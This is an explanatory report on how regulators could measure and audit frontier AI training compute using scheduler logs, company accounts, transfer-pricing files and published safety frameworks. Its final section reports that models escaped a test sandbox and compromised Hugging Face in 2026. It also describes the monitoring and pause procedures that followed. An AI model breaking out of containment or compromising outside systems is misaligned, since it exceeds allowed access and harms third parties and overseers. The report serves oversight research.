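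If too few machines are free, the scheduler stops less important jobs to make room, which engineers call preemption. Borg kills the lower-priority job and puts it back in the queue, although jobs in the production range can't preempt each other. At Meta, MAST handles tens of thousands of workloads a day. The average workload is preempted once, which raises the number of scheduling attempts to about 100,000 a day.

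Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, found that among jobs on the TPUs Google uses for its own work, small and extra-large ones had the steadiest access to chips. They think restarting an extra-large job wastes so much computing time that the scheduler evicts medium-sized jobs instead. This fits Dai's memory of 2024, when a big run continued while other people's research stopped. A scheduler designed only to avoid waste would favor the biggest jobs even without the priority that Pichai describes to investors.

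An interrupted job can resume from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. MAST saves a checkpoint before it preempts a job and saves others at intervals in case a machine fails. Most jobs at Meta take two or three minutes to set up again, but a very large language model can take ten minutes or more.

Singularity can save the complete state of any job without the user having to write code for it, and resume the job at the same instruction in another data center or another part of the world. It can also change the number of GPUs a job uses while the job is running. A program written for 1,000 parallel workers might run on 1,000 GPUs in the morning and on 500 in the afternoon, with two workers taking turns on each GPU and no change to the program. An estimate of chip-hours based on the number of workers in the job's settings would then be twice the true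 figure for the afternoon.

Elapsed time is similarly unreliable. Microsoft planned to sell capacity in tiers. Shukla and colleagues give illustrative guarantees of 95% for the premium tier and 70% for the standard tier, while the basic tier had no guarantee. A job that would need 100 hours on dedicated GPUs could therefore take up to about 105 hours in the premium tier and 143 in the standard tier.

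The software records these events as they happen. Borg stores every job submission and every later event in a database that staff can query, along with detailed figures on the resources each task used. Google used the data to find faults, plan capacity and charge teams for usage. Charging provides some check on the records' accuracy, because a team that pays for machines out of its budget has some reason to complain about a wrong bill. The check is weaker than it would be with an outside customer, because the team and the people who run the machines work for the same company and nobody loses real money.

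### Very large jobs in the data

Jeon and colleagues collected 75 days of logs from Philly in late 2017, covering 96,260 jobs from 14 groups of users on hundreds of machines with thousands of GPUs. Most of the work involved image classification, speech recognition and similar tasks. The researchers grouped jobs by the number of GPUs they used, and the top category was more than eight. About 30% of jobs failed or were stopped by the user, and only about 0.5% ran for more than a week. The dataset remained popular with researchers for years, but it predates large language models.

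Those models changed the pattern. *GFS* (2025) compares requests for GPUs in July 2020 and October 2024 and finds that demand changed fundamentally. The 2024 figures come from a production cluster of 10,365 GPUs. The paper also describes "GPU hoarding", which slows the turnover of chips and makes the shortage worse. Wongpanich and colleagues show that extra-large jobs took a growing share of Google's internal TPU work over one year, but they don't say how many chips count as extra-large.

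MAST gives the best sense of how unusual a frontier run is. Half of the GPU workloads used 16 or fewer GPUs, 90% used 64 or fewer, and 99% used 128 or fewer. The largest, the main training phase of a language model, used tens of thousands. The hypothetical 100,000-chip run described at the start would be almost 800 times as large as a job at the 99th percentile. An inspector could sort a log of such jobs by number of chips and find the frontier runs on the first page. Averages for a whole fleet are of little help because they hide a handful of enormous jobs among tens of thousands of ordinary ones.

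The largest training runs also no longer fit in one building. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 16,000 GPUs for months, according to its paper *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024). Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) write in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that those GPUs were all in one building, while Llama 4 was trained on more than 100,000 GPUs across several. They are preparing for models that will need millions of GPUs, spread over regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart, because no single site can get enough electricity. Two years earlier, Choudhury and colleagues had written that splitting a job between regions would slow it down unacceptably.

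An inspector who examined the logs at one of these buildings might see only part of a run and mistake it for a complete, smaller one. The useful record is at the top level of MAST, which keeps a single global queue for all regions, with regional schedulers and local cluster managers below it. If regulators required records site by site, as rules about factories often do, they would get the less informative ones.

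### Chips held and calculations done

On average, 98% of Meta's GPUs were allocated to a workload, but Choudhury and colleagues warn that an allocated GPU may be doing very little, for example because it is waiting for data from other machines. On Philly, GPUs in use were busy only about 52% of the time. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a report in which Cast AI, a company that sells cloud optimization, put average GPU utilization at 5% across 23,000 clusters.

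None of these percentages can be used directly in the formula for FLOP. Monitoring tools commonly report the share of time a chip is active, and a chip can be active all day while running at a quarter of its peak speed.

Google has a better measure. Wongpanich and colleagues divide the efficiency of the TPU fleet into three factors:

productivity = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

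Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's time in which jobs have all the chips they need at the same time, and it exceeded 95% for jobs of every size. Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which a job makes progress that it saves. Program goodput compares the ideal time for the calculation with the actual time.

To find the ideal time, Google's software examines the program before it has been optimized for the chip and estimates how many floating-point operations it requires. This may be the most useful detail for a regulator in all of these papers, because it means Google can estimate FLOP from the program itself, without asking the team that wrote it or guessing at utilization. Google uses the estimate to find slow programs, but multiplying it by the number of times the program runs would give the size of a job.

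For a single job, runtime goodput multiplied by program goodput is roughly equivalent to utilization. If the invented run had a runtime goodput of 90% and a program goodput of 44%, its utilization would be about 40%, the figure assumed earlier. But runtime goodput excludes work lost in a crash. If a machine fails an hour after the last checkpoint, Google's measure leaves out that hour of calculations, even though the chips performed them. A law that set a threshold in FLOP would have to specify whether it counted all the computing performed or only the computing that went into the model.

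Wongpanich and colleagues also limit their data to internal workloads, so Google can evidently separate its own TPU use from its customers'. They can break the data down further by model type, by product area, and by whether a job trains a model or serves users. However, one of the published charts labels the categories only as segments A, B and C and gives values relative to a baseline, because the company chose not to print the absolute figures it has.

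### What a log entry contains

The descriptions by Jeon and colleagues and by Verma and colleagues are detailed enough to compare field by field.

| Field | Microsoft's Philly | Google's Borg |
|---|---|---|
| Who | User and the group whose quota applies | Job name and owner |
| Hardware | GPUs requested and allocated | Resources requested and used by each task |
| When | Arrival, allocation and finish | Every submission and later event |
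| Exit state | Passed, killed or unsuccessful | Finished, failed, killed, evicted or lost |
| Utilization | Readings for each server every minute | Detailed usage for each task |
| Purpose | None described | None described |
| Model being trained | None described | None described |
| Link to an earlier job | Retries of the same job only | A job can wait for another to finish |

The first five rows cover nearly everything in an ordinary cloud invoice and much more. A provider would rarely know from an invoice how often a customer's job had crashed or when its GPUs were half idle.

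A regulator would get stuck on the last three rows. A job's name may suggest its purpose, but an engineer can call a job anything. Borg lets users postpone one job until another has finished, which suggests the two are connected, but the second job might continue training the first one's model, test it, or merely need the same machines. MAST groups related jobs, such as data preparation, training and evaluation, into one workload, but this doesn't connect jobs across separate submissions.

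A company's own systems may also contain fields that a published description leaves out. Jeon and colleagues had the scheduler's log and the text output of each training program, which often mentions the model, its settings and the step the training has reached. Microsoft AI's operators could look up much the same information for MAI-Thinking-1. Meta's accounting tools were meant to report usage and cost by type of model. So the information often exists, but in a form meant for people who already know how to interpret it.

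### Forty entries for one run

The missing link between jobs matters most when the law sets a threshold for a whole training run. Take the invented 30-day run of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP again, and suppose that the team stops the job every 18 hours, perhaps to adjust a setting or replace some machines, and submits it again. The log then contains 40 entries. Eighteen hours are 64,800 seconds, so each entry represents:

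100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 64,800 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

No entry reaches 10^25, so a program searching the log for single jobs above the American threshold of 10^26 would find none, even though every entry is accurate and nobody tried to hide anything.

Forty pieces is a plausible number. At Meta, 99% of GPU workloads ran for 66 hours or less before an interruption, and half ran for 20 minutes or less. The number of pieces depends heavily on what the software counts as a new job. Philly retried failed jobs automatically and kept the attempts together as one job. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021), which compares Philly with four other clusters, calculates that counting each attempt separately would lower Philly's average job duration to 17,398 seconds, a little under five hours, even though the chips did the same work. So an automatic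 restart usually stays within one log entry, while a restart by an engineer probably creates a new one.

An auditor could use the checkpoints to reconstruct the run. The first job starts with an untrained model and saves a checkpoint, the second loads that checkpoint and saves its own, and so on until the fortieth saves the finished model. The auditor would start with the job that saved the finished model, find the job that had saved the checkpoint it loaded, and repeat this until she reached a job that had loaded nothing. Then she would add up the 40 amounts. To do this, she needs two more fields in every entry, one for the checkpoint the job loaded and one for the checkpoints it saved. She would also need other tests to establish that the company had not deleted any entries.

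Recording those fields looks feasible. Singularity intercepted programs' requests to open, read and write files, because it had to move changed files along with a job. Meta's planning software tracks which tables of data each job reads, so that it can store the data near the right chips. Together, these features show that software at this level can observe what goes into a job and what comes out, although neither company built them to trace a model's history.

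Real runs would be harder to audit. Suppose jobs 18 to 20 go badly and the team returns to the checkpoint from job 17. The log now has 43 entries, but an auditor tracing the finished model back through its checkpoints would find only 40 jobs. The other three used about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP but didn't contribute to the finished model. Whoever writes the rule would have to decide whether to count them.

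Branches cause the opposite problem, overcounting. The three specialist models behind MAI-Thinking-1 shared one base, so an auditor who traced each specialist back to the beginning and added the three totals would count the base three times. The auditor has to collect all the jobs in the model's ancestry first, then count each one once.

Two cruder methods need no checkpoints. A regulator could add up everything a team ran in a given period. The total would include every unrelated experiment as well as the whole run, so it would give only an upper limit on the run's computing power. Or the regulator could ask to see every job on more than, say, 10,000 chips. That would catch all 40 entries, since each used 100,000 chips. A developer could stay within the limit by using 10,000 chips for 300 days, but few companies would want to wait ten months for a model that rivals could train in one. As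 a first filter, the number of chips seems to work better than FLOP per job, and every scheduler described here records it.

### Approval, retention and access

Verma and colleagues describe no step at which Borg checks whether someone has approved the project. The design doesn't need one, because Google decides beforehand who gets capacity.

In Meta's procedure, senior people approve capacity early on. Threads submits a plan, the leadership approves it, and months later an engineer submits a job and selects a budget to bill. An investigator could trace the job to the budget, then to the capacity contract, and then to the leaders who agreed that Threads should have a certain number of GPUs. Meta's post mentions no comparison between the job and the purpose stated in the plan, so an engineer with access to the budget could apparently train something the leaders had never heard of.

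The owner of a job may not be responsible for its final form either. Borg let certain administrators change or delete any job in a cell, and Meta lets its machine-learning engineers move jobs up and down the queue. A complete log would show who made each change, but the papers don't describe the logs in that much detail.

Verma and colleagues write that Google kept the logs of a finished task "for a while" to help with debugging, but they don't say how long it kept those logs or its database of job events. Jeon and colleagues collected Philly logs over 75 days, but Microsoft may have kept them for much longer or deleted them soon afterwards. Microsoft AI doesn't say how long it keeps records in its long-term database either. A run can take months, and an investigation might begin a year after it ends, so a company that kept job logs for 90 days could meet all its engineers' needs and still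 have no logs from the run to give an investigator.

Borg regularly saved a snapshot of its state and a list of all changes since the last snapshot, so engineers could restore a cell's state at any past moment and replay what had happened. They did this to reproduce bugs, but an investigator could in principle use the same files to establish which jobs had occupied which machines at a given time. Engineers could also use the snapshots to repair Borg's state by hand in an emergency, so an investigator would want to know who could edit them and whether edits were recorded. Google's engineers had no reason to discuss this in 2015, when only their colleagues were likely to read the files.

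## What company accounts show about charges between cloud and research

Engineers may delete a job log once they no longer need it. Financial records tend to last longer, because tax authorities can ask about them years later and outside auditors check a sample every year. If the finance department converts a research team's chip-hours into dollars, a training run also leaves a trace in the company's books. The public sees only totals from those books, but Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each explain briefly in their annual reports how they divide the cost of shared computers. Alphabet's British subsidiary DeepMind also has to publish what other Alphabet companies pay it for research.

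### How a company prices its own chips

With chargeback, a team pays for the chips it uses from its own budget. In a weaker form, usually called showback, the team sees what its use cost but doesn't pay, so its manager has less reason to check the figures. Both require someone to measure the use and set a price.

One option is to set the internal price at cost. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and network, costs $44,000, and the company expects to use it for five years, or 43,800 hours. The hardware then costs about $1 an hour. If electricity, buildings and staff add 50 cents an hour, the internal rate is $1.50. If the company instead expected to use the chip for four years, the hardware would cost about $1.25 an hour and the rate would be $1.75. These numbers are invented, but any real rate also depends on how long the company assumes the equipment will last.

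Companies change these assumptions. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it would spread the cost of its data centers over 25 years instead of 15. For a new $1 billion building, that would reduce the yearly expense from about $67 million to $40 million. An internal rate based on cost would then fall slightly, even though the computing had not changed.

The company could instead charge its researchers the market price that an outside customer would pay. The research budget then includes the profit the company gives up by not renting the chips out. Or it could set a scarcity price, which rises until teams want no more chips than are available, as in Google's old internal auctions. This price can change from week to week, so two identical runs might cost very different amounts.

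The hypothetical run uses 100,000 chips for 720 hours, or 72 million chip-hours. It costs $108 million at the internal rate of $1.50 per chip-hour and $216 million at a hypothetical market price of $3.

A regulator can't convert dollars to FLOP without knowing the hourly rate, the type of chip and the utilization. Suppose it finds a charge of $108 million for a training run. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the money paid for the whole run of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the American threshold. At $3, it bought half as many chip-hours and only 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the lower rate, but with utilization of 30% instead of 40%, the total would be about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A chip with twice the peak speed would double any of these results.

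Group accounts also leave out charges between a company's own businesses. If Google's cloud business bills Google's researchers $108 million, it records $108 million more income and they record $108 million more in expenses. These entries cancel out when Alphabet combines the accounts of its businesses, so its total profit is the same whether the cloud business charges the researchers, only tells them the cost, or does neither.

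### Three ways of dividing the bill

Listed American companies have to report separate results for their main lines of business, which accountants call segments. When several segments share a data center, the company must either divide the cost among them or leave it out of every segment's results. The finance department may divide the cost on its own, so the allocation doesn't prove that any team received a bill.

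Amazon has three segments: North American retail, international retail and AWS. According to *Segment Information* in its annual report for 2025, Amazon divides its technology infrastructure and the yearly depreciation on it among the segments by usage, with most going to AWS. The retail segments' share can change from quarter to quarter with busy seasons and new products. Amazon must therefore measure each segment's usage in some way, though a split among three segments needs far less detail than a split among teams.

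Amazon also reports "no internal revenue transactions" between the segments. When the retail division uses AWS computers, it takes on a share of the cost, but AWS doesn't count that as a sale. AWS's $128.7 billion of sales for 2025 therefore excludes the retail division's GPU use. Project Greenland's managers may have had internal prices, but the accounts don't show whether they did.

It's harder to tell where Amazon records the cost of training its own models, because they don't appear in the segment note. If Amazon counts the group that builds them as part of AWS, the cost of its training runs is included in the segment's $83.1 billion in operating expenses, along with the cost of serving Anthropic and every other customer. AWS's depreciation rose 61%, from $13.3 billion in 2024 to $21.5 billion in 2025, while its sales rose 20%. Amazon was clearly adding equipment very fast, but these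 figures don't separate machines for customers from machines for in-house research.

Alphabet comes closer to reporting the cost of in-house training separately. According to its *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, Alphabet manages its technical infrastructure centrally and allocates the cost to its segments "as a service cost", generally by usage, headcount or revenue. The exception is some shared AI research. Alphabet reports the salaries for this research, and the cost of the infrastructure used to develop its general AI models, outside the segments under Alphabet-level activities. In the same annual report, Alphabet says this heading covers centralized research, mainly by Google DeepMind, on the frontier models that serve its businesses.

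Google Cloud can therefore sell access to Gemini without its reported profit bearing the full cost of developing the model. To keep that cost separate, Alphabet's accountants need at least an estimate of the computing that went into its general models. A regulator would want that figure, but Alphabet publishes it only as part of a larger total. According to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, the total also includes philanthropy, shared finance and legal costs, some fines and settlements, severance pay, charges for giving up office space, and gains or losses on currency hedging. A large fine could therefore raise the total in a year when Google trained less. Alphabet doesn't say in these passages whether Google DeepMind pays for its chips from a budget or the finance department just records their cost at group level.

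Microsoft uses yet another method. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, it says that several segments benefit from its spending on AI infrastructure and training, and that it generally divides the operating expenses among them by relative gross margin. Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of what the company sold. That year, the segment that includes Office earned 51% of Microsoft's gross margin, the one that includes Azure earned 35%, and the one that includes Windows and Xbox earned 14%. If Microsoft applied those shares to the invented $108 million run, the segments would bear about $55 million, $38 million and $15 million, respectively.

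The Windows and Xbox segment would bear its $15 million even if none of its products used the model. Its managers couldn't lower the charge by using fewer chips, and they would have little reason to dispute a usage figure that doesn't affect their results. Amazon's method is better for an outside investigator in this respect, because a segment that is charged too much has some reason to complain.

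Microsoft also writes that it doesn't allocate assets to segments in its internal reports, and that it would be "impracticable" to identify how much depreciation each segment bears. Amazon publishes both assets and depreciation by segment. Microsoft's engineers can look up which job is on which machine, and Hood knew roughly how much faster Azure would have grown if it had received all the new GPUs. Microsoft can evidently track its chips in other records, even though its segment accounts, which serve a different purpose, don't show where the chips are used.

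Research computing does affect other figures in Microsoft's accounts. The company counts the cost of serving Azure customers as a cost of revenue and the cost of AI training as research and development, an operating expense. If a cluster moves from customers to researchers, its depreciation should move from the first category to the second, so the accountants need some estimate of who used it. Research and development cost $35.6 billion in the year to June 2026, up 9%. Microsoft attributes the increase partly to computing capacity, but also to AI staff, data and write-downs at Xbox. On the July call, Hood cited the same shared research spending as a reason for higher operating expenses in all three segments.

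None of this shows whether Azure bills Suleyman's laboratory. The annual report would be the same whether Microsoft charged the laboratory for every GPU-hour and then spread the total across the segments, or spread the cost without billing the laboratory.

### DeepMind's British accounts

An internal charge is easier to see when it passes between legally separate companies. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company Google bought in 2014, must file its own accounts, and its income comes from the rest of the group. DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2018) records income of £54 million for 2017, described as technical service fees. For 2019, DeepMind reported £266 million as research and development remuneration. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 reports income of £1,325 million.

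Alphabet pays for research internally, at least here, but it pays DeepMind for the researchers' work. With a cloud bill, DeepMind would instead pay for what its researchers use, and the charge would be among its costs. DeepMind's administrative expenses fell from £1,391 million in 2023 to £1,114 million in 2024, and the directors attribute this to lower "recharges from group undertakings", meaning bills from other Alphabet companies.

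Those bills may include computing, but the directors don't say so in their explanation. Other Alphabet companies employ all of DeepMind's staff, so staff costs presumably reach DeepMind as a recharge too. The £277 million drop could reflect fewer chips, fewer people, a lower internal price, or a decision to leave some costs with another company in the group. The drop came in the year when, by Dai's account, a large run displaced other research at Google, so it isn't good evidence that training fell.

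DeepMind's energy figures suggest that the company doesn't operate the computers that train Gemini. It reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours in 2024, including heating. If each chip in the invented run drew one kilowatt, including its share of server and cooling power, the run would use 72 million kilowatt-hours in a month, nearly ten times DeepMind's total for the year. DeepMind counts only operations it controls, so the electricity for big runs must appear in some other company's figures.

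A research company can have income without customers, as OpenAI's British subsidiary does. *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, explains that the American parent reimburses the subsidiary's costs and adds a margin, an arrangement called cost-plus. The subsidiary earned £293 million in 2025 and made a pre-tax profit of £31.7 million, about 12% of its costs, while OpenAI as a whole lost billions. Under cost-plus, higher spending in London produces higher income in London, and neither figure measures how many chips the researchers used elsewhere.

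DeepMind's income was about 10% above its administrative expenses in 2023 and 19% above them in 2024. This is compatible with some form of cost-plus pricing, but the margin isn't constant. A change in the formula or in what counts as a cost would also change the income, even if the research stayed the same.

The company also represents less of Google's AI work than its name suggests. It transferred its intellectual property to another Alphabet company in 2019. Its directors reported that Google's 2023 merger of its AI laboratories had no effect on the company's operations, although it reorganized the laboratory most people call DeepMind. In August 2026, insider.gr's *Google* cited a Financial Times report that Google was moving control of its AI work from London to Silicon Valley. If the payments move too, the British accounts will show even less about Gemini.

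Other Alphabet subsidiaries publish larger but less informative internal charges. The Irish Times' *Google Ireland revenue rises on higher search use* (2026) reported that intercompany expenses had raised Google Ireland's administrative costs to €72.9 billion in 2025. Google Ireland mostly sells advertising, and even the $216 million version of the invented run would be well under 1% of those costs.

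### The tax records behind a charge

Companies in the same group could reduce their taxes through the prices they charge each other, which tax specialists call transfer prices. If an American parent overpaid its subsidiary in a low-tax country, for example, the group's profit would move there. Most countries therefore apply the arm's-length principle, which requires related companies to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would have agreed to.

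The group has to be able to justify these prices. Britain requires large multinationals to keep a master file on the whole group and a local file on the British company. In the United States, a company that hasn't prepared such documents risks a penalty if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later makes a substantial correction to its prices. The documents typically cover what each company does, its assets and risks, the terms of the contract between them, and how the price compares with deals between unrelated companies. DeepMind's should include the reasons £1,325 million was a reasonable payment for its research, and probably the basis for the recharges, including any for computing.

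A regulator would learn much more from these files than from the published accounts, and tax disputes can give companies a reason to keep the files for more than twenty years. Microsoft remains under IRS audit, or open to it, for every tax year after 2003. In the company's 2024 financial year, the IRS proposed corrections for 2004 to 2013, mainly about the prices Microsoft's own companies charged each other.

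However, transfer-pricing files explain prices, usually for a whole year and a whole category of services. A tax inspector who wants to know whether DeepMind's margin is reasonable doesn't need a list of training runs. The rules also apply to separate companies, mostly in different countries. If a cloud business and a research laboratory belong to the same American corporation, a charge between them doesn't affect its taxable profit, so it needs no transfer-pricing file. The biggest in-house runs could easily be missing from these files for that reason.

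Company accounts may also list assets by legal ownership rather than physical location. Microsoft reported $175 billion of long-lived assets outside the United States in June 2026, but it classifies them by the location of the company that controls them, so the data centers themselves may be somewhere else.

### What the auditors check

Deloitte audits Microsoft's accounts and EY audits DeepMind's. Both firms gave clean opinions on the latest accounts described here. Deloitte also audited Microsoft's internal control over financial reporting, the procedures meant to keep its books accurate. Microsoft's management is responsible for keeping records that reflect its transactions in reasonable detail, and for preventing or promptly detecting any unauthorized use of company assets that could materially affect the accounts.

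Although chips are company assets, that last duty doesn't cover most unapproved training runs, because they are too small to be "material". Auditors often start from about 5% of profit when they decide how large an error would matter to investors. For Microsoft, 5% of operating income is about $7.8 billion, or roughly 72 runs at $108 million each. Deloitte may have used a lower figure, but one unapproved run would still have to be enormous to matter on cost alone. A $108 million run would stand out much more in DeepMind's accounts if another Alphabet company recharged the cost to DeepMind. It would come to about £85 million at 2024 exchange rates, nearly 8% of DeepMind's administrative expenses.

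Deloitte singled out two matters in its audit of Microsoft: revenue from customers and the dispute with the IRS. For revenue, it read a sample of customer contracts and checked how Microsoft had accounted for them. It doesn't mention testing the split of GPUs between Azure and the researchers, and it would have less reason to, because moving a cost from one segment to another leaves total profit unchanged. Customer records are therefore audited in a way that internal compute records apparently aren't.

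American executives who knowingly certify a false financial report can go to prison, and British directors may approve accounts only if they are satisfied that the accounts give a true and fair view. But an accurate total for research spending satisfies those duties even if nobody could say which model the money paid for.

The figures also arrive too late to stop a training run. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, an entry in Britain's company register, gave 30 September 2025 as the deadline for the 2024 accounts. The directors signed them on 23 July, almost nineteen months after the start of the year they covered. Microsoft publishes its audited report faster, about a month after its financial year ends, but a run that finished in July 2025 wouldn't have reached the audited accounts until a year later. Microsoft also publishes segment results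 every quarter, which it marks as unaudited unless otherwise noted.

A company's accounts would be more useful to an investigator who could see individual entries as well as totals. If the company deleted the logs of the hypothetical training run, it would still have to record the $108 million cost of the run's chips and electricity somewhere, perhaps as another team's research or as idle capacity. If it recorded the cost as another team's research, an investigator with both the ledger and the remaining logs could ask that team which jobs the charge covered.

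## What published policies and incident reports show about approving and stopping large runs

If a company's ledger includes the cost of a training run, someone presumably had the authority to spend the money, but that person may never have asked whether the run was safe. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. All three frameworks describe reviews of what a model can do, but none names anyone who has to approve a large run on safety grounds before it starts.

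OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about stopping runs, because both paused some training in 2026 after their models broke into other organizations' computers during security tests. Both companies rent most of their chips, so not everything in their reports applies to a company that owns its chips. But the reports describe in unusual detail how a large developer halts training, decides what may resume, and restarts it.

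### Three policies centered on release

The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, each of which describes a dangerous thing a model might be able to do. Amazon, for example, has one for a model that could guide a non-expert through making and using a biological or chemical weapon. Staff test the model, and if it reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) work similarly but differ from Amazon's in when the tests happen and who acts on the results.

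| | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a review | First release of a frontier model, or a large gain in ability in a later version | A model covered by frontier AI laws, or heavy fine-tuning | A new frontier model or a major update |
| When | Before release outside Google, and after post-training runs | During and after pre-training, after post-training, and before release | During training and before release |
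| Who decides | An "appropriate governance function" | Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Senior leadership |
| What they decide | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Whether to deploy | Whether to launch |
| Written record | A safety case at the critical levels | Test documentation and a recommendation | A report if the model crosses a threshold, and published information at launch |
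| Safety approval before a run starts | None described | None described | None described |

For the invented 30-day run, the first fixed test under Google DeepMind's policy might come well after day 30, once the team has finished post-training (the later phases, such as reinforcement learning). Google DeepMind also says it assesses risks "as appropriate" throughout development, so its staff may test earlier. Microsoft and Amazon both promise tests during training but don't say how soon or how often. A single test on day 29 would seem to satisfy either policy, though by then the team would have used nearly all of the 10^26 FLOP.

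A practical reason for testing late is that no working model exists when pre-training begins, so a reviewer would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models or the previous generation. Reinforcement learning starts with a model that already works, so staff can test that model first. This stage is also riskier than pre-training, because the model often runs code and uses other tools as it learns.

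If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind sets one condition on training it further. The model's weights must have a recommended level of protection against theft, or another level that the company judges adequate. The company must also reduce the risk of harm to an acceptable level before releasing the model, but not before developing it further. A model that could greatly help with cyberattacks can therefore go into another training run if the company thinks the weights are protected well enough. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether training must stop while staff make that judgment.

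Google DeepMind also requires a review of some internal uses of its models. It classes using a model to automate AI research as a high-risk internal deployment, and once the model reaches certain thresholds, the governance function must accept the risk before the model is used this way. A training run could therefore come under review because a model helps conduct it, but the reviewers would be assessing that model, and the policy wouldn't require them to assess the one being trained.

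Google DeepMind doesn't say who belongs to the governance function. Its section on governance is one paragraph long, and a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it thin. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, concluded that the frameworks of five developers, including Google DeepMind, sometimes lacked clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits.

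Google DeepMind's definition treats different versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run". This would help an investigator, because staff can apply the definition only if they know which run each version came from. The published descriptions of Google's scheduler don't include this link between jobs, so the company probably records it somewhere else.

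Microsoft is the only one of the three with a trigger based on computing power. It tests any model it fine-tunes (trains further for a particular purpose) using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the invented run, a third is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or ten days on the same cluster. If the original came from another company and its total is unknown, Microsoft uses a third of 10^25 FLOP. To apply the rule, staff must add up the computing used by the fine-tuning jobs, so Microsoft has its own reason to calculate a total that its older job logs didn't include. Microsoft doesn't say whether abandoned branches count.

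Microsoft also goes further than the others by promising to pause "development and deployment" if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. It doesn't say who would order the pause, which would last until safety methods had improved enough, so a lot is left to judgment. Companies can also withdraw such promises. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

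Amazon gives the clearest list of who must be told when a model crosses a threshold. The testers report it to the senior vice president for the team that built the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the planned safeguards and decide whether to launch. An investigator would know whom to interview, although one of those people, the senior vice president, is in charge of the model's development. Amazon promises not to deploy a dangerous model but doesn't promise to stop training it.

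The resulting records are mostly about the model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*, by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, describes how Amazon staff tested that model for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon's governance rules set no retention period for such evaluations. The company keeps records of physical access to its data centers for at least ten years, so it may still have records of who entered a building long after it has deleted the logs of what the computers there were doing.

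### How OpenAI held and restarted its largest run

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a separate model still in development, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

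OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, even if the company has no plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The rule covers training more directly than Google DeepMind's or Amazon's, but it still depends on someone having tested a model.

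OpenAI's account of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes several separate stops. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI halted research-cluster work in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed changes first. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to collect evidence about how the model behaved.

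OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A regulator who could see only the largest runs would have thought the hold was over.

OpenAI's staff cleared workloads one at a time, so they must have had some list of which were stopped, which were cleared, and which still needed work. Such a list would be a record of safety approvals at close to the level of individual jobs. However, OpenAI doesn't describe the list or name anyone who approved the restart, and neither post mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt releases and calls the July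 incident the arrangement's most significant test so far.

OpenAI also described a procedure for stopping work already under way. Software monitors what models do during reinforcement learning and during tests that involve tools. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing the invented cluster for half an hour would idle 50,000 chip-hours, worth $75,000 at the invented internal rate of $1.50 per chip-hour.

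OpenAI estimates that the monitoring itself uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running of models) it covers. Anyone accounting for all of a company's chips would need to list this use separately. If the computing power for monitoring came out of research teams' own quotas, they would have a reason to want less monitoring.

OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" that it planned to delay Astra, a White House official told Axios. The official's wording suggests that OpenAI had no duty to report the delay, and the government did not need records to learn of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so it might not cover a model that is still in training.

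### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and proposes written safety cases before frontier runs continue. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low, and engineers in other dangerous industries have long used them. Google DeepMind already requires one before it releases a model that has reached a critical level.

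A case for release is mostly about what users might do with the model, but a case for training would have to address what the model might do before it has any users. It would presumably cover what the model could reach from its training environment, how monitors would notice a problem, and whether staff could stop the run in time.

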